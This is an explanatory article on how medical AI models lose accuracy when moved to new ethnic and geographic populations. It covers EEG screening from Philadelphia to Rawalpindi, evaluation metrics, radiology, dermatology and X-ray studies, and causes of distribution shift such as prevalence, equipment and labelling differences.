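# How medical AI models perform across ethnic and geographic populations, and the shortage of non-Western biosignal data

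## What does it mean for a medical AI model to work in a new population?

Medical AI models estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. They learn from the records of past patients, most of whom lived in a few rich countries. Clinics elsewhere then use the models on people whose illnesses, doctors and equipment may differ from those in the training records. Whether a model still works there is hard to determine, partly because "works" and "population" each have several meanings.

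Engineers might use recordings from only Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia to train a model that separates normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A military hospital in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, might then use the model to screen its own patients. *The NMT Scalp EEG Dataset* (Khan, Ul Ain and colleagues, 2022) counts 134 qualified neurologists in Pakistan in 2013, for 212 million people, and most of them worked in three cities. Neurologists also spend much of their time on EEGs that turn out to be normal. A model that picked out the suspicious recordings would let a rural clinic refer only the patients who need a specialist.

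But Philadelphia and Rawalpindi differ in more than their patients. The Rawalpindi hospital records on a Contec KT88-2400 and measures each voltage against linked electrodes on the ears. The two hospitals' recordings were also labeled "abnormal" in different ways. At Temple, neurologists wrote ordinary clinical reports. Software later extracted the label from each report and students checked it, according to *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025). In Rawalpindi, hospital staff labeled each recording and two neurologists reviewed the label. If the neurologists disagreed, the team left the recording out, which probably removes some of the hardest cases from any test that uses the collection. So when the model errs in Rawalpindi, the patient's origin is only one possible reason. Researchers call any such difference between the training data and the data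 a model is used on a distribution shift.

### What the recordings contain

An EEG is a biosignal, meaning an electrical or optical recording of the body over time. Each channel records the voltage between one electrode and a reference, which may be another electrode or an average of several. The Rawalpindi recordings have 19 scalp channels with 200 readings a second and last about 15 minutes, so a typical one contains about 3.4 million numbers. A neurologist examines the traces for signs such as brief spikes that suggest epilepsy or rhythms too slow for the patient's age. An EEG can be abnormal for many reasons, so the label "abnormal" is not a diagnosis by itself.

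An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. The ECGs in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) are standard ten-second recordings with 12 "leads", each a view of the heart from a different angle.

In photoplethysmography (PPG), a sensor shines light through or onto the skin and measures how much reaches a detector. The amount varies with each heartbeat as blood fills the vessels, which is how smartwatches measure a pulse. The pulse oximeter, the clip that nurses put on a finger, compares two colours of light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries.

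### From recording to decision

Software first cleans the signal, for instance by filtering out mains hum, and converts it to a fixed number of readings per second. Most models can process only a short stretch at a time. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared models with limits between 4 and 60 seconds, and therefore cut each long recording into chunks. The model turned each chunk into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a classifier converted the average of those lists into a prediction. A screening model's prediction is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the EEG is to be abnormal.

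Averaging scores across windows works for classifying a whole recording, but it could easily hide a spike that lasts a fraction of a second. Systems that look for short events therefore score each window separately. The report-writing system in *ERIA* (2026) moves a one-second window along the EEG in quarter-second steps and marks the stretches that score 0.50 or more.

That 0.50 is a threshold, which a clinic uses to decide from the model's score whether to refer a patient or send them home. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that doctors should set the threshold by weighing the consequences of each kind of mistake. In their example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively on everyone with a risk of 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary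 extensive operations for each necessary one. With a threshold of 50%, they would accept at most one. A 50% threshold seems too strict for an EEG screen in Philadelphia, where a needless referral takes up a few minutes of a specialist's time. In rural Pakistan, a needless referral may send the patient on a long journey and take a scarce appointment from someone else. The best threshold could therefore differ between the two places even if the model performed identically in both.

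Many recent EEG models begin as foundation models. Engineers pretrain a large network on unlabelled recordings, often by hiding parts of the signal and training the network to fill them in. *PRISM* (Lahiri, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) hides 55% of the signal. The trained encoder, the part that produces embeddings, can then be used for many tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reuse, rather than size, makes a model a foundation model. To adapt one to screening in Rawalpindi, engineers need some labelled recordings and must choose how to train on them. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a simple classifier on top, so the result depends on what the encoder already captures. Fine-tuning also continues training the encoder, which can bring out patterns that pretraining missed. With few patients, however, it can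 overfit, which means fitting chance features of their recordings that other patients don't share.

### Scoring the model on 100 patients

Imagine 100 patients in Rawalpindi, 20 of whom have an abnormal EEG. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model gives only three possible scores.

| Score | Patients | Abnormal | Normal | Decision at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | Refer |
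| 25% | 20 | 5 | 15 | Send home |
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 57 | Send home |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal EEGs that the model flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of normal EEGs that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Changing the threshold to raise one tends to lower the other. For example, lowering the threshold to 20% raises sensitivity to 85% (17 of 20) but reduces specificity to 71% (57 of 80).

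At the original threshold, the model's accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 84%, only four percentage points above the 80% that a program calling every EEG normal would get. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each class, here sensitivity and specificity. It is 75% for the model and 50% for the program that calls every EEG normal.

A doctor who receives the referrals may care more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have an abnormal EEG. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%. It depends heavily on how common abnormal EEGs are. If only one patient in 20 had one, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would drop to 24%.

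AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with an abnormal EEG scores higher than a random patient with a normal one, with ties counting half. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one abnormal and one normal EEG. The abnormal EEG scores higher in 1,149 pairs and ties in 342, so the AUROC is (1,149 + 342/2) / 1,600, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

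Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 20 patients with a score of 25%, five have an abnormal EEG. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In an extreme example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every woman's predicted cancer risk by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even the women at highest risk then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

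A milder version could easily happen in Rawalpindi. Kastrati and colleagues counted 1,472 abnormal recordings among the 2,993 in the Temple collection, or about half. Among the imagined patients, one in five has an abnormal EEG. The odds of an abnormal EEG are therefore about 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 4 where the model is used. If normal and abnormal EEGs otherwise looked the same in both places, a model that was well calibrated in Philadelphia would give every patient odds about four times too high. The three scores in the table would rise to 86%, 57% and 17%.

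The patients' scores are still in the same order, so the AUROC is still about 0.83. But the middle group's scores are now above the 50% threshold, so the clinic refers 40 patients instead of 20. Balanced accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, because sensitivity rises more than specificity falls. Anyone who looked only at AUROC and balanced accuracy would conclude that the model works well in the new population, and would miss that the neurologists' workload has doubled.

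### Which patients are in the test

All these measures also depend on whose recordings are in the test set. Internal testing uses patients from the same source as the training data. Engineers might hold back a fifth of the Temple patients, or split them all into five groups and test on each group in turn. Both methods help detect overfitting, provided that no patient appears on both sides of a split. A high score is evidence of how well the model works on Temple patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling the held-back patients "independent", since they come from the same dataset as the others.

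External validation tests the finished model on patients from a hospital or country that supplied none of its training data. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the model must be tested exactly as its developers specified it. If the Rawalpindi team fine-tuned it on local recordings first, they would be testing a different model. Riley and colleagues also distinguish two aims that are often both called external validation. A test in a similar hospital with similar patients checks reproducibility, and a test in a deliberately different population checks transportability. The Temple model could pass an external validation at another Philadelphia hospital, but that would be little evidence that it works in Pakistan. Success in Rawalpindi would not show that it works in Lucknow or Lagos either. Performance varies between places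 and over time, and Collins and colleagues conclude that a model can never be proven valid in all settings and at all times.

A subgroup comparison tests whether a model errs more often for some patients than for others within one hospital. The machines and staff are much the same for everyone, although groups may still differ in age, illness or how late they come for help. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, distinguish the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's performance at its original hospital and at a new one, from disparity, which is the difference in error rates between groups of patients at the new hospital.

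A model can keep its overall sensitivity at a new hospital and still work less well for one group of patients there. Suppose it detects 80% of abnormal EEGs at its home hospital, and the new hospital has 1,000 patients with abnormal EEGs, 900 from the majority group and 100 from a minority. If the model detects 738 in the majority (82%) and 62 in the minority (62%), its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it misses minority patients about twice as often (38% versus 18%). A model might also work equally well for Black and white patients in Philadelphia but fail for everyone in Rawalpindi, if the Philadelphia data included no recordings from a machine like the one used in Rawalpindi.

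### Race, ethnicity, ancestry and country

Studies that compare a model's performance across subgroups usually group patients by race, ethnicity or ancestry, which describe different things. Race divides people by perceived physical differences, along lines that societies have drawn for social and political reasons. Ethnicity rests on shared culture, such as language, religion, diet or nationality, and sometimes on a common origin. Ancestry is about descent, and Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) note in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* that researchers may define it by where someone's forebears lived, by family tree or by DNA. They recommend that patients report their own race and ethnicity wherever possible, because an observer's guess often differs from the patient's answer.

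A patient's reported race or ethnicity can also change with their circumstances or with the form. The US census, for example, has let people report more than one race only since 2000. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* points out that the same person may belong to different racial or ethnic groups in different societies. "Asian" on a US form covers people with roots anywhere from Pakistan to Japan, so a model may pass a test on "Asian patients" in California that included hardly any South Asians. "Non-Western", which covers people from outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, is even broader.

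A person's country can mean where they were born, where they live now or where their ancestors came from. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) calls geographic proximity "a crude surrogate for shared environment". But country of residence matters a great deal for a biosignal model, because it largely determines which machine makes the recording and which doctor labels it.

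Two Indian cousins, one in London and one in Lucknow, have similar ancestry and would probably give the same ethnicity on a form. The Londoner's EEG is recorded on a British hospital's equipment, and a neurologist who trained in Britain may well read it. The cousin in Lucknow has different equipment and a different neurologist, and is more likely to have epilepsy caused by a tapeworm infection of the brain, which is common in India and rare in Britain. Comparing the cousins therefore keeps ancestry roughly constant while almost everything else varies. If the Londoner is instead compared with a white patient on the same ward, the equipment and doctors stay roughly the same, but race, ethnicity and ancestry all vary together. Moving a model from Philadelphia to Rawalpindi changes all of these factors at once.

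## How much accuracy do medical AI models lose in new populations?

The most direct way to measure this loss is to compare a model's results in internal testing and external validation, but many research teams never run the external test. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) instead compares models with human practitioners. It pools 171 studies of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using, for purposes such as finding cancers on scans or diagnosing sepsis. The studies covered 209,772 patients, and in each comparison the model and the practitioners judged the same cases.

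The average model was right 82.9% of the time in the country or city where it was developed, compared with 77.3% for the practitioners. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .45).

The averages of 82.9% and 74.1% come from different studies, with different models and different diseases, so the gap of about nine percentage points is not a measured drop in any one model's accuracy. Practitioners' accuracy, a rough control, was only one point lower in the second group. This suggests that those cases were only slightly harder, which leaves a loss of perhaps eight points from the change in population.

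It is unknown how much of the accuracy loss is related to ethnicity or nationality. Chen and colleagues group models tested in another country with models tested in another city, and they don't report separate figures. A model developed in Shanghai and tested in Beijing would be included in the same average as one developed in Boston and tested in Hanoi.

In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7% and the practitioners 82.2%, a gap of 5.5 points, which is about as much as the models led by in their home populations. The difference is not statistically significant (P = .48), but only about 5% of the patient groups, or roughly eight studies, came from these countries, and so few studies could easily miss a real deficit. No study came from a low-income country. It therefore seems too generous to extend to lower-middle-income countries what Chen and colleagues call a "performance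 parity paradox", in which models lose their lead in underrepresented populations but still match the doctors.

Differences by race were smaller. The models scored 82.0% for White and Asian patients and 79.7% for Black and multiracial patients. But when a study did not report race, the team inferred it from the country, so this is partly another comparison between countries.

### The same model on scans from two places

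The comparison is cleaner in radiology, where Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, included only studies that tested a CT or MRI model both internally and externally. They screened 318 records, excluded 211 at the first stage for lack of an external test, and found six studies that met all the criteria.

| Task | Original source | Independent patients |
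|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | AUROC 0.91 | AUROC 0.90 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.93 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.91 |
| MRI of the nasopharynx | AUROC 0.92 | AUROC 0.88 |
| Bone metastases, CT | Balanced accuracy 86.8% | Balanced accuracy 83.4% |
| Neck fractures, CT | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

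The median loss of AUROC is about 0.03, based on only four of the six studies. The independent groups ranged from 120 to 1,247 cases. But an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, which Suleman and colleagues cite, found that 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

The fracture model had the worst result in the table. It detected about as many fractures as before, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 30 in every 100 people without a fracture. The new patients were older people with injuries, and Suleman and colleagues suspect that changes in ageing spines or poorer scans caused the extra false alarms. They also rate this study at high risk of bias, because the researchers selected 50 patients with fractures and 50 without instead of enrolling patients in the order they arrived.

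The largest drop in Suleman and colleagues' review probably has more to do with age than with ethnicity. They do not group the six studies by whether the patients' ethnicity or country changed. They mention differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patients, but no study allows them to measure the effect of each.

### Skin images

Dermatology is an obvious place to look for gaps in accuracy between ethnic groups, because photographs of rashes and moles show skin colour. The large public image archives consist mostly of images of light skin. In 2022 a Stanford team published Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The set covers the full Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to sunlight, from type I (the palest) to type VI (the darkest). Several studies of that period found lower accuracy on dark skin, and many researchers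 concluded that the archives needed more images of dark skin.

Later work confirms that models are, on average, less accurate on darker skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. In the six studies that reported results by skin type, the AUROC was 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. The setting mattered at least as much, with an AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 on smartphone images. If the images of darker skin came more often from phones or community clinics, the setting would explain part of the gap between skin types, and pooled averages can't separate the two effects.

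The archives also differ from clinics in poor countries in the diseases they cover. They contain many images of moles and skin cancers, whereas the clinics mostly see infections and inflammation. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of disease mix from that of skin tone. They trained a network on 35,346 images of cancers and other growths from Western archives, then tested it by linear probing, which fits a linear classifier to the network's features. Its balanced accuracy on held-back images of the same kind was 0.62 across eight diagnoses, compared with 0.125 for guessing.

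Kunwor and colleagues then tested the model on SCIN, a collection of 6,517 images from American internet users that mostly shows rashes, infections and other conditions missing from the cancer archives. Its balanced accuracy across seven categories was 0.21, only slightly above the 0.14 expected from guessing, even though the team had trained a new classifier on SCIN images so that the model could choose among the right categories. They also checked how often an image's ten nearest neighbours, by the network's measure of similarity, had the same label. The share was 42 percentage points above chance for the cancer images but only 6 points above chance for SCIN. The network had learned to tell a melanoma from a mole but had retained little that would help distinguish eczema from ringworm. A general-purpose vision model with no dermatological training did better on SCIN, with a balanced accuracy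 of 0.31.

On the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset, the four models tested had gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy between their best and worst skin-tone groups. The gaps did not consistently favor lighter or darker skin, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that models lose more accuracy on unfamiliar diseases than on unfamiliar skin tones. They are probably right, but their comparison makes the difference look larger than it is. The DDI task has only two answers, benign or malignant, so guessing scores 0.5, and a gap of 0.14 is more than a quarter of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The camera also changed along with the diseases, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. The archives contain images from dermoscopes, which magnify the skin, while SCIN contains pictures that members of the public sent in.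 The skin-tone gap is also uncertain, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images and subtracting the worst group's score from the best group's would give a gap above zero even if skin tone had no effect. Both test collections are American, so the study can suggest what might happen in a poorer country but did not test it there.

Figures from India suggest how much skin diseases can differ between populations. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) describes DermaCon-IN, a collection of 5,450 clinical images from India, of which 2,227 show infections. A model trained only to recognise moles and cancers would be unable to diagnose most of these patients, whatever their skin colour.

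The most dramatic figure in this literature fits the same explanation. Kamulegeya and colleagues found that a skin-image app was right 17% of the time for patients with type VI skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* gives the app's reported accuracy for lighter skin as 69.9%. Skin colour alone doesn't seem to explain the 53-point gap, because the app was right about 80% of dermatitis cases and none of the fungal infections, though all these patients had equally dark skin. The 69.9% also comes from the app's own training results, which usually overstate a model's accuracy.

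### Chest X-rays

Many newer X-ray models are vision-language models, which learn to match words with images from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. A user can then describe a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and get a score for how well an X-ray matches the description. Many of these models learned from the same collection of about 377,000 X-rays from one hospital system in Boston.

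In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten published models, most of them of this type, on 466,135 X-rays in twelve collections from the United States, Spain, Vietnam, Japan, China and Germany. Seven collections were public. The other five came from hospitals in China, Japan and Germany, and none of the models had been trained on them. For each finding in each collection, the team set the threshold so that the model detected 95% of the cases. They then measured how many of the X-rays without the finding the model correctly classified as negative.

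The best models cleared 42 or 43 in every 100 on the public collections. On the hospital collections, the two strongest vision-language models, MAVL and MedKLIP, lost 13 and 9 percentage points. DenseNet, an older kind of network that learned from labels, lost 15. None of them would save a radiologist much work even without that loss. Across all the collections, about four in five of the X-rays that the leading models flagged were false alarms.

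These losses are hard to attribute to new populations. DenseNet had trained on most of the public collections, so part of its loss reflects losing the advantage of familiar data. The divide between public and private collections also doesn't match the divide between Western and non-Western ones, since two of the five hospital collections are German and the Vietnamese one is public. MAVL, MedKLIP and DenseNet were the top three models in the United States, Vietnam, Japan and China, but did not take all of the top three places in Spain or Germany. Rankings don't measure absolute accuracy, but this pattern fits poorly with the expectation that problems begin outside the West.

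The type of finding made a larger difference than the type of collection. Averaged over nine models, specificity was 34% for findings that spread across the lungs and 15% for small ones such as nodules. A hospital that sees more patients with small findings would therefore get worse results from the same software than a neighboring hospital that sees fewer.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's errors differ between groups of patients. The study tested CheXzero, another model trained on the Boston reports, on five public X-ray collections. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero matched or beat radiologists on three findings, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94, but its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. In Boston, it was more likely to classify sick patients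 as healthy if they were Black, female or under 40, and this error rate was higher still for Black women.

Such differences also appeared in Spain. On 39,053 X-rays from Alicante, the miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest difference was 24 points for multiple nodules, but only 102 X-rays showed them. The Spanish and Vietnamese collections do not record race, so all the ethnic comparisons use American data.

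Part of the gap may come from using the same threshold for every group. Yang and colleagues found that the groups whose illnesses the model missed more often also got fewer false alarms. This would be expected if the model ranked patients about equally well within each group but gave some groups lower scores overall, making a single threshold too high for them. The harm to missed patients is the same either way, but this problem would be easier to fix than an inability to detect their disease.

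*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of group comparison to three models and 1.3 million X-rays. More images make the estimated differences between groups more precise, but those differences don't measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new population.

### Drug doses from patient records

A model that reads patient records may face a harder problem, because the correct answer can vary with ancestry. One example is the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if the patient takes too much. Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* that African Americans need an average of 5.7 mg a day, Europeans 5.1 mg and Asians 3.4 mg, even after allowing for clinical differences. Genes explain some of the variation in dose. One variant that affects it is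 present in 90% of Asians, 37% of Europeans and 14% of Africans.

A model trained only on data from Asian patients could therefore give African American patients too low a dose. This prediction is based on averages, and there is little evidence to test it. Fülöp and colleagues reviewed 14 studies with about 122,000 patients, and none came from Africa or South America. Only five of the 14 used patients' genetic data.

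One of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, measured its model's error on outside patients. On patients from the original population, the model missed the right dose by an average of 1.0 mg a day, compared with 1.3 mg for physicians. On outside patients, both missed by 1.8 mg. The model's error grew by 80%, but the physicians' error also grew, by almost 40%. The outside patients were evidently harder to dose, so it would be unfair to blame the whole increase on the model. Many studies of transfer have no human comparison, so their readers can't make this correction.

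### Language models

People now use general-purpose chatbots to ask about images of moles. A study by Patel Housley and colleagues, described in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on melanoma. It was right 71% of the time on skin types I–II and 42% on types V–VI. It caught all the melanomas on the lightest skin and 43% of those on the darkest, but there were so few melanomas on the darkest skin that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 75%.

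Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, tested a later model on 460 lesions, 92 in each of five skin-tone groups. They found no systematic decline on darker skin, but the model's accuracy was already too low to fall much. When it had to call a lesion malignant or benign from a dermoscope image, its balanced accuracy was about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

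The results for each group are also less even than the conclusion suggests. GPT-5.2 detected 79% and 83% of the malignant lesions in the two darkest groups, but only 38% to 48% in the three lighter ones. Frederickson and colleagues compared the groups on a score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each group had 92 lesions, so the uneven results may be due to chance. They don't support the idea that the model is worse on dark skin. The two studies used different images, so they can't show whether the newer model closed a gap or never had one on these lesions.

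Tech Square ATL's *When Western-Trained AI Meets African Healthcare* describes two projects on African medicine. AfriMed-QA exposed gaps in the performance of medical language models, and Africa Health Check uses a dataset built around African medicinal plants to examine how the models respond to traditional treatments. By one estimate in the article, about 80% of people in Africa rely on herbal remedies for primary care, yet most medical AI systems rarely mention them. A model could get full marks on an American medical exam and still fail to ask a patient in Ghana which herbs they take. Comparing scores on that exam wouldn't reveal the problem, because the exam doesn't cover herb use.

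### Models that kept their accuracy

Some models keep most of their accuracy in new populations, or would with a small change. The COVID-19 model in the CT table lost only 0.01 of AUROC on independent patients. Its sensitivity fell from 88% to 83%, but its specificity rose from 87% to 91%. It still ranked patients almost as well as before, and the old threshold had probably become slightly too strict. A hospital most concerned about missed infections could have lowered the threshold.

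In tuberculosis screening, software scores a chest X-ray, and people above a chosen threshold go on to a laboratory test. Xu and colleagues cite one comparison of 12 commercial products on 774 people in a single country, and another of seven products on 3,901 people across seven countries. In such head-to-head studies, performance depended on the threshold, and the number of false alarms varied. A programme that adopts the manufacturer's threshold may therefore send more people for testing than its laboratory can handle, or miss patients it expected to find. If it first runs the software on local X-rays with known results, it can choose a threshold that fits the number of tests it can afford.

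Local thresholds have limits, though, because a new threshold can't fix a model that ranks cases poorly. Xu and colleagues set a separate threshold for every collection, and the leading models still lost 9 to 15 points of specificity.

Developers can also prepare a model before using it elsewhere. For the multiple sclerosis model, Brugnara and colleagues used a second network to generate artificial lesions and added them to the training scans. On outside patients, AUROC was 0.93 with the artificial lesions and 0.84 without them. Suleman and colleagues also credit training on patients from several hospitals. The bone metastasis model was trained this way and lost 3.4 points of balanced accuracy. The prostate model was too, but it lost as much AUROC as any model in the table. Six studies, each of a different disease, are too few to determine how much the extra hospitals helped.

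### The range of losses, and the results nobody publishes

When researchers have tested the same model in its original population and in a new one, its AUROC has usually fallen by a few hundredths, though a sizeable minority of models lost 0.10 or more. Specificity is less stable and can drop by 10 to 25 percentage points even when sensitivity holds. Near-total failures happen mostly when the new patients have diseases that the model was not trained to recognize. Ethnicity may well account for part of the ordinary losses, but hardly any of these studies compared ethnic groups with the same disease, equipment and setting.

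Published accuracy losses may also be smaller than real ones, because a team whose model fails at a second hospital has reason to fix it or drop it instead of writing it up. In the warfarin review, all six studies from China reported positive results, while the North American results were mixed. The Chinese models may have been better, or may have had easier tests on patients much like those they were trained on, but unpublished failures could also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about low- and middle-income countries in general, where unpublished failures would make AI look better than it is. They also had to exclude 339 of the 510 studies of mature models they found because the reports lacked details about the patients or the results.

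Research on bias could overstate the gaps between groups, since a large gap makes a more striking paper than no gap. Tjiu and Lu ran a standard statistical test for publication bias and found no clear sign of it (P = .18). But that test checks whether small studies report unusually high accuracy. It would not detect whether researchers had compared results by skin tone, found no gap and left the comparison out. Twelve of the 18 studies Tjiu and Lu analyzed gave no results by skin tone.

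## Why do models fail when the population changes?

A medical AI model learns how recordings go with diagnoses in one group of patients. Let x be a recording and y its diagnosis. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the probability of each combination of the two, such as a slow EEG with the label "abnormal". There are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

A model trained in Philadelphia can fail in Rawalpindi if any of four distributions differs between the two places. P(x) is the mix of recordings at a clinic, and P(y) is how common each diagnosis is. P(y|x) is the chance of a diagnosis given a particular recording, which the model tries to estimate. P(x|y) is the range of recordings from people with a given diagnosis. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) sorts these differences by cause, which is useful because each cause needs a different remedy.

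### Different patients

A population shift is a change in who the patients are. Age is one example, because EEG rhythms speed up during childhood. The alpha rhythm, a wave of roughly ten cycles a second (10 Hz), is strongest at the back of the head when the eyes are closed. *The Acceptability, Feasibility, and Utility of Portable Electroencephalography to Study Resting-State Neurophysiology* (Bhavnani, Parameshwaran and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from 977 three-year-olds and 1,199 adults in villages in Haryana, India. The alpha rhythm averaged 8.4 Hz in the children and 10.7 Hz in the adults. A 7 Hz rhythm would be unremarkable in one of those children but might suggest disease in an adult.

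Suppose engineers train a model on adults and a clinic uses it on children. If the model's input includes each patient's age along with the signal, only the distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed. Many of the children's recordings are unlike the training data, so the model does badly on them until engineers add some to the training data. If the input doesn't include age, the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), has changed too, because a 7 Hz rhythm now usually comes from a healthy child.

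The probability of disease given the same input, P(y|x), can also differ between racial groups. Tall waves on an ECG are a traditional sign of thickened heart muscle. Healthy Black adults have taller waves on average than healthy white adults, so the same height is weaker evidence of disease in a Black patient. A model trained mostly on white patients would tend to raise false alarms for Black patients, unless it used another ECG feature that distinguishes thickened muscle from naturally tall waves.

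### A rarer disease

A prevalence shift is a change in P(y). For example, an EEG model might have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. A referral clinic where 30% of patients are ill uses it first, and then a screening programme uses it in villages where 3% of people are ill.

| Per 1,000 people | Referral clinic (30% ill) | Villages (3% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 270 | 27 |
| Ill, missed | 30 | 3 |
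| Healthy, flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Healthy, cleared | 630 | 873 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 79% | 22% |

The model distinguishes ill people from healthy people equally well in both places. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by nine (90% divided by 10%) wherever the patient lives. In the clinic the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, and in the villages from 3:97 to 27:97. AUROC doesn't change either, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of people who are ill.

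According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024), differences in prevalence are easy to correct in simple linear models. In this example, engineers could divide every patient's predicted odds by about 14, the ratio of the starting odds in the two places.

The correction works only if ill people's recordings look the same in both places, and they may not. Some causes of a disease are more common at one site than another. In epilepsy caused by a tapeworm cyst, the cyst irritates one spot in the brain, so the spikes tend to come from one part of the scalp. Some inherited epilepsies produce spikes across the whole scalp. A model trained on patients with inherited epilepsy could miss many Indian patients whose epilepsy comes from tapeworm, and its AUROC would fall. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this a manifestation shift and warns that nobody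 can correct it without strong assumptions about how the disease differs.

Prevalence seldom changes alone, even between hospitals in one city. Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, trained ten models at one Istanbul hospital to predict heart attacks, strokes, deaths and similar events in the month after surgery. Such events occurred in 3.8% of patients there and 10.1% at a second Istanbul hospital, where even the model with the best-balanced results underestimated patients' risk. The second hospital's patients were also older and less fit, and more of them needed emergency surgery.

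### Different machines and different labels

An acquisition shift comes from the equipment, its settings or the recording procedure. Mains electricity alternates at 60 Hz in the United States and 50 Hz in Pakistan, so software that filters out only 60 Hz interference leaves the 50 Hz interference in Pakistani recordings. The choice of reference electrode also changes the signal. Electrodes on the ears pick up some of the same brain activity as nearby scalp electrodes, which reduces the voltage between them. A model trained on recordings with a different reference could mistake this smaller voltage for a weak rhythm.

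Equipment can change even within one project. Bhavnani and colleagues found that their signal got worse as the headsets were used more, so a model could lose accuracy over several months in the same villages. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) simulated shifts by changing which images were in the test set. Performance dropped considerably when the set included only lower-quality images, and also when it included only patients with additional illnesses.

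An annotation shift is a change in how doctors assign labels. Healthy people who are drowsy sometimes produce sharp-looking waves that resemble epileptic spikes. A neurologist who worries about missing epilepsy may label such an EEG abnormal, while a colleague elsewhere labels it normal. The recording is the same but P(y|x) has changed. Adjusting the signal won't fix this, so someone has to relabel at least part of the data.

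### Shortcut learning

Differences between hospitals can also mislead a model during training. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The best-known example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

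A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. But when the two hospitals were scored separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so the combined figure made it look better than it was at either one.

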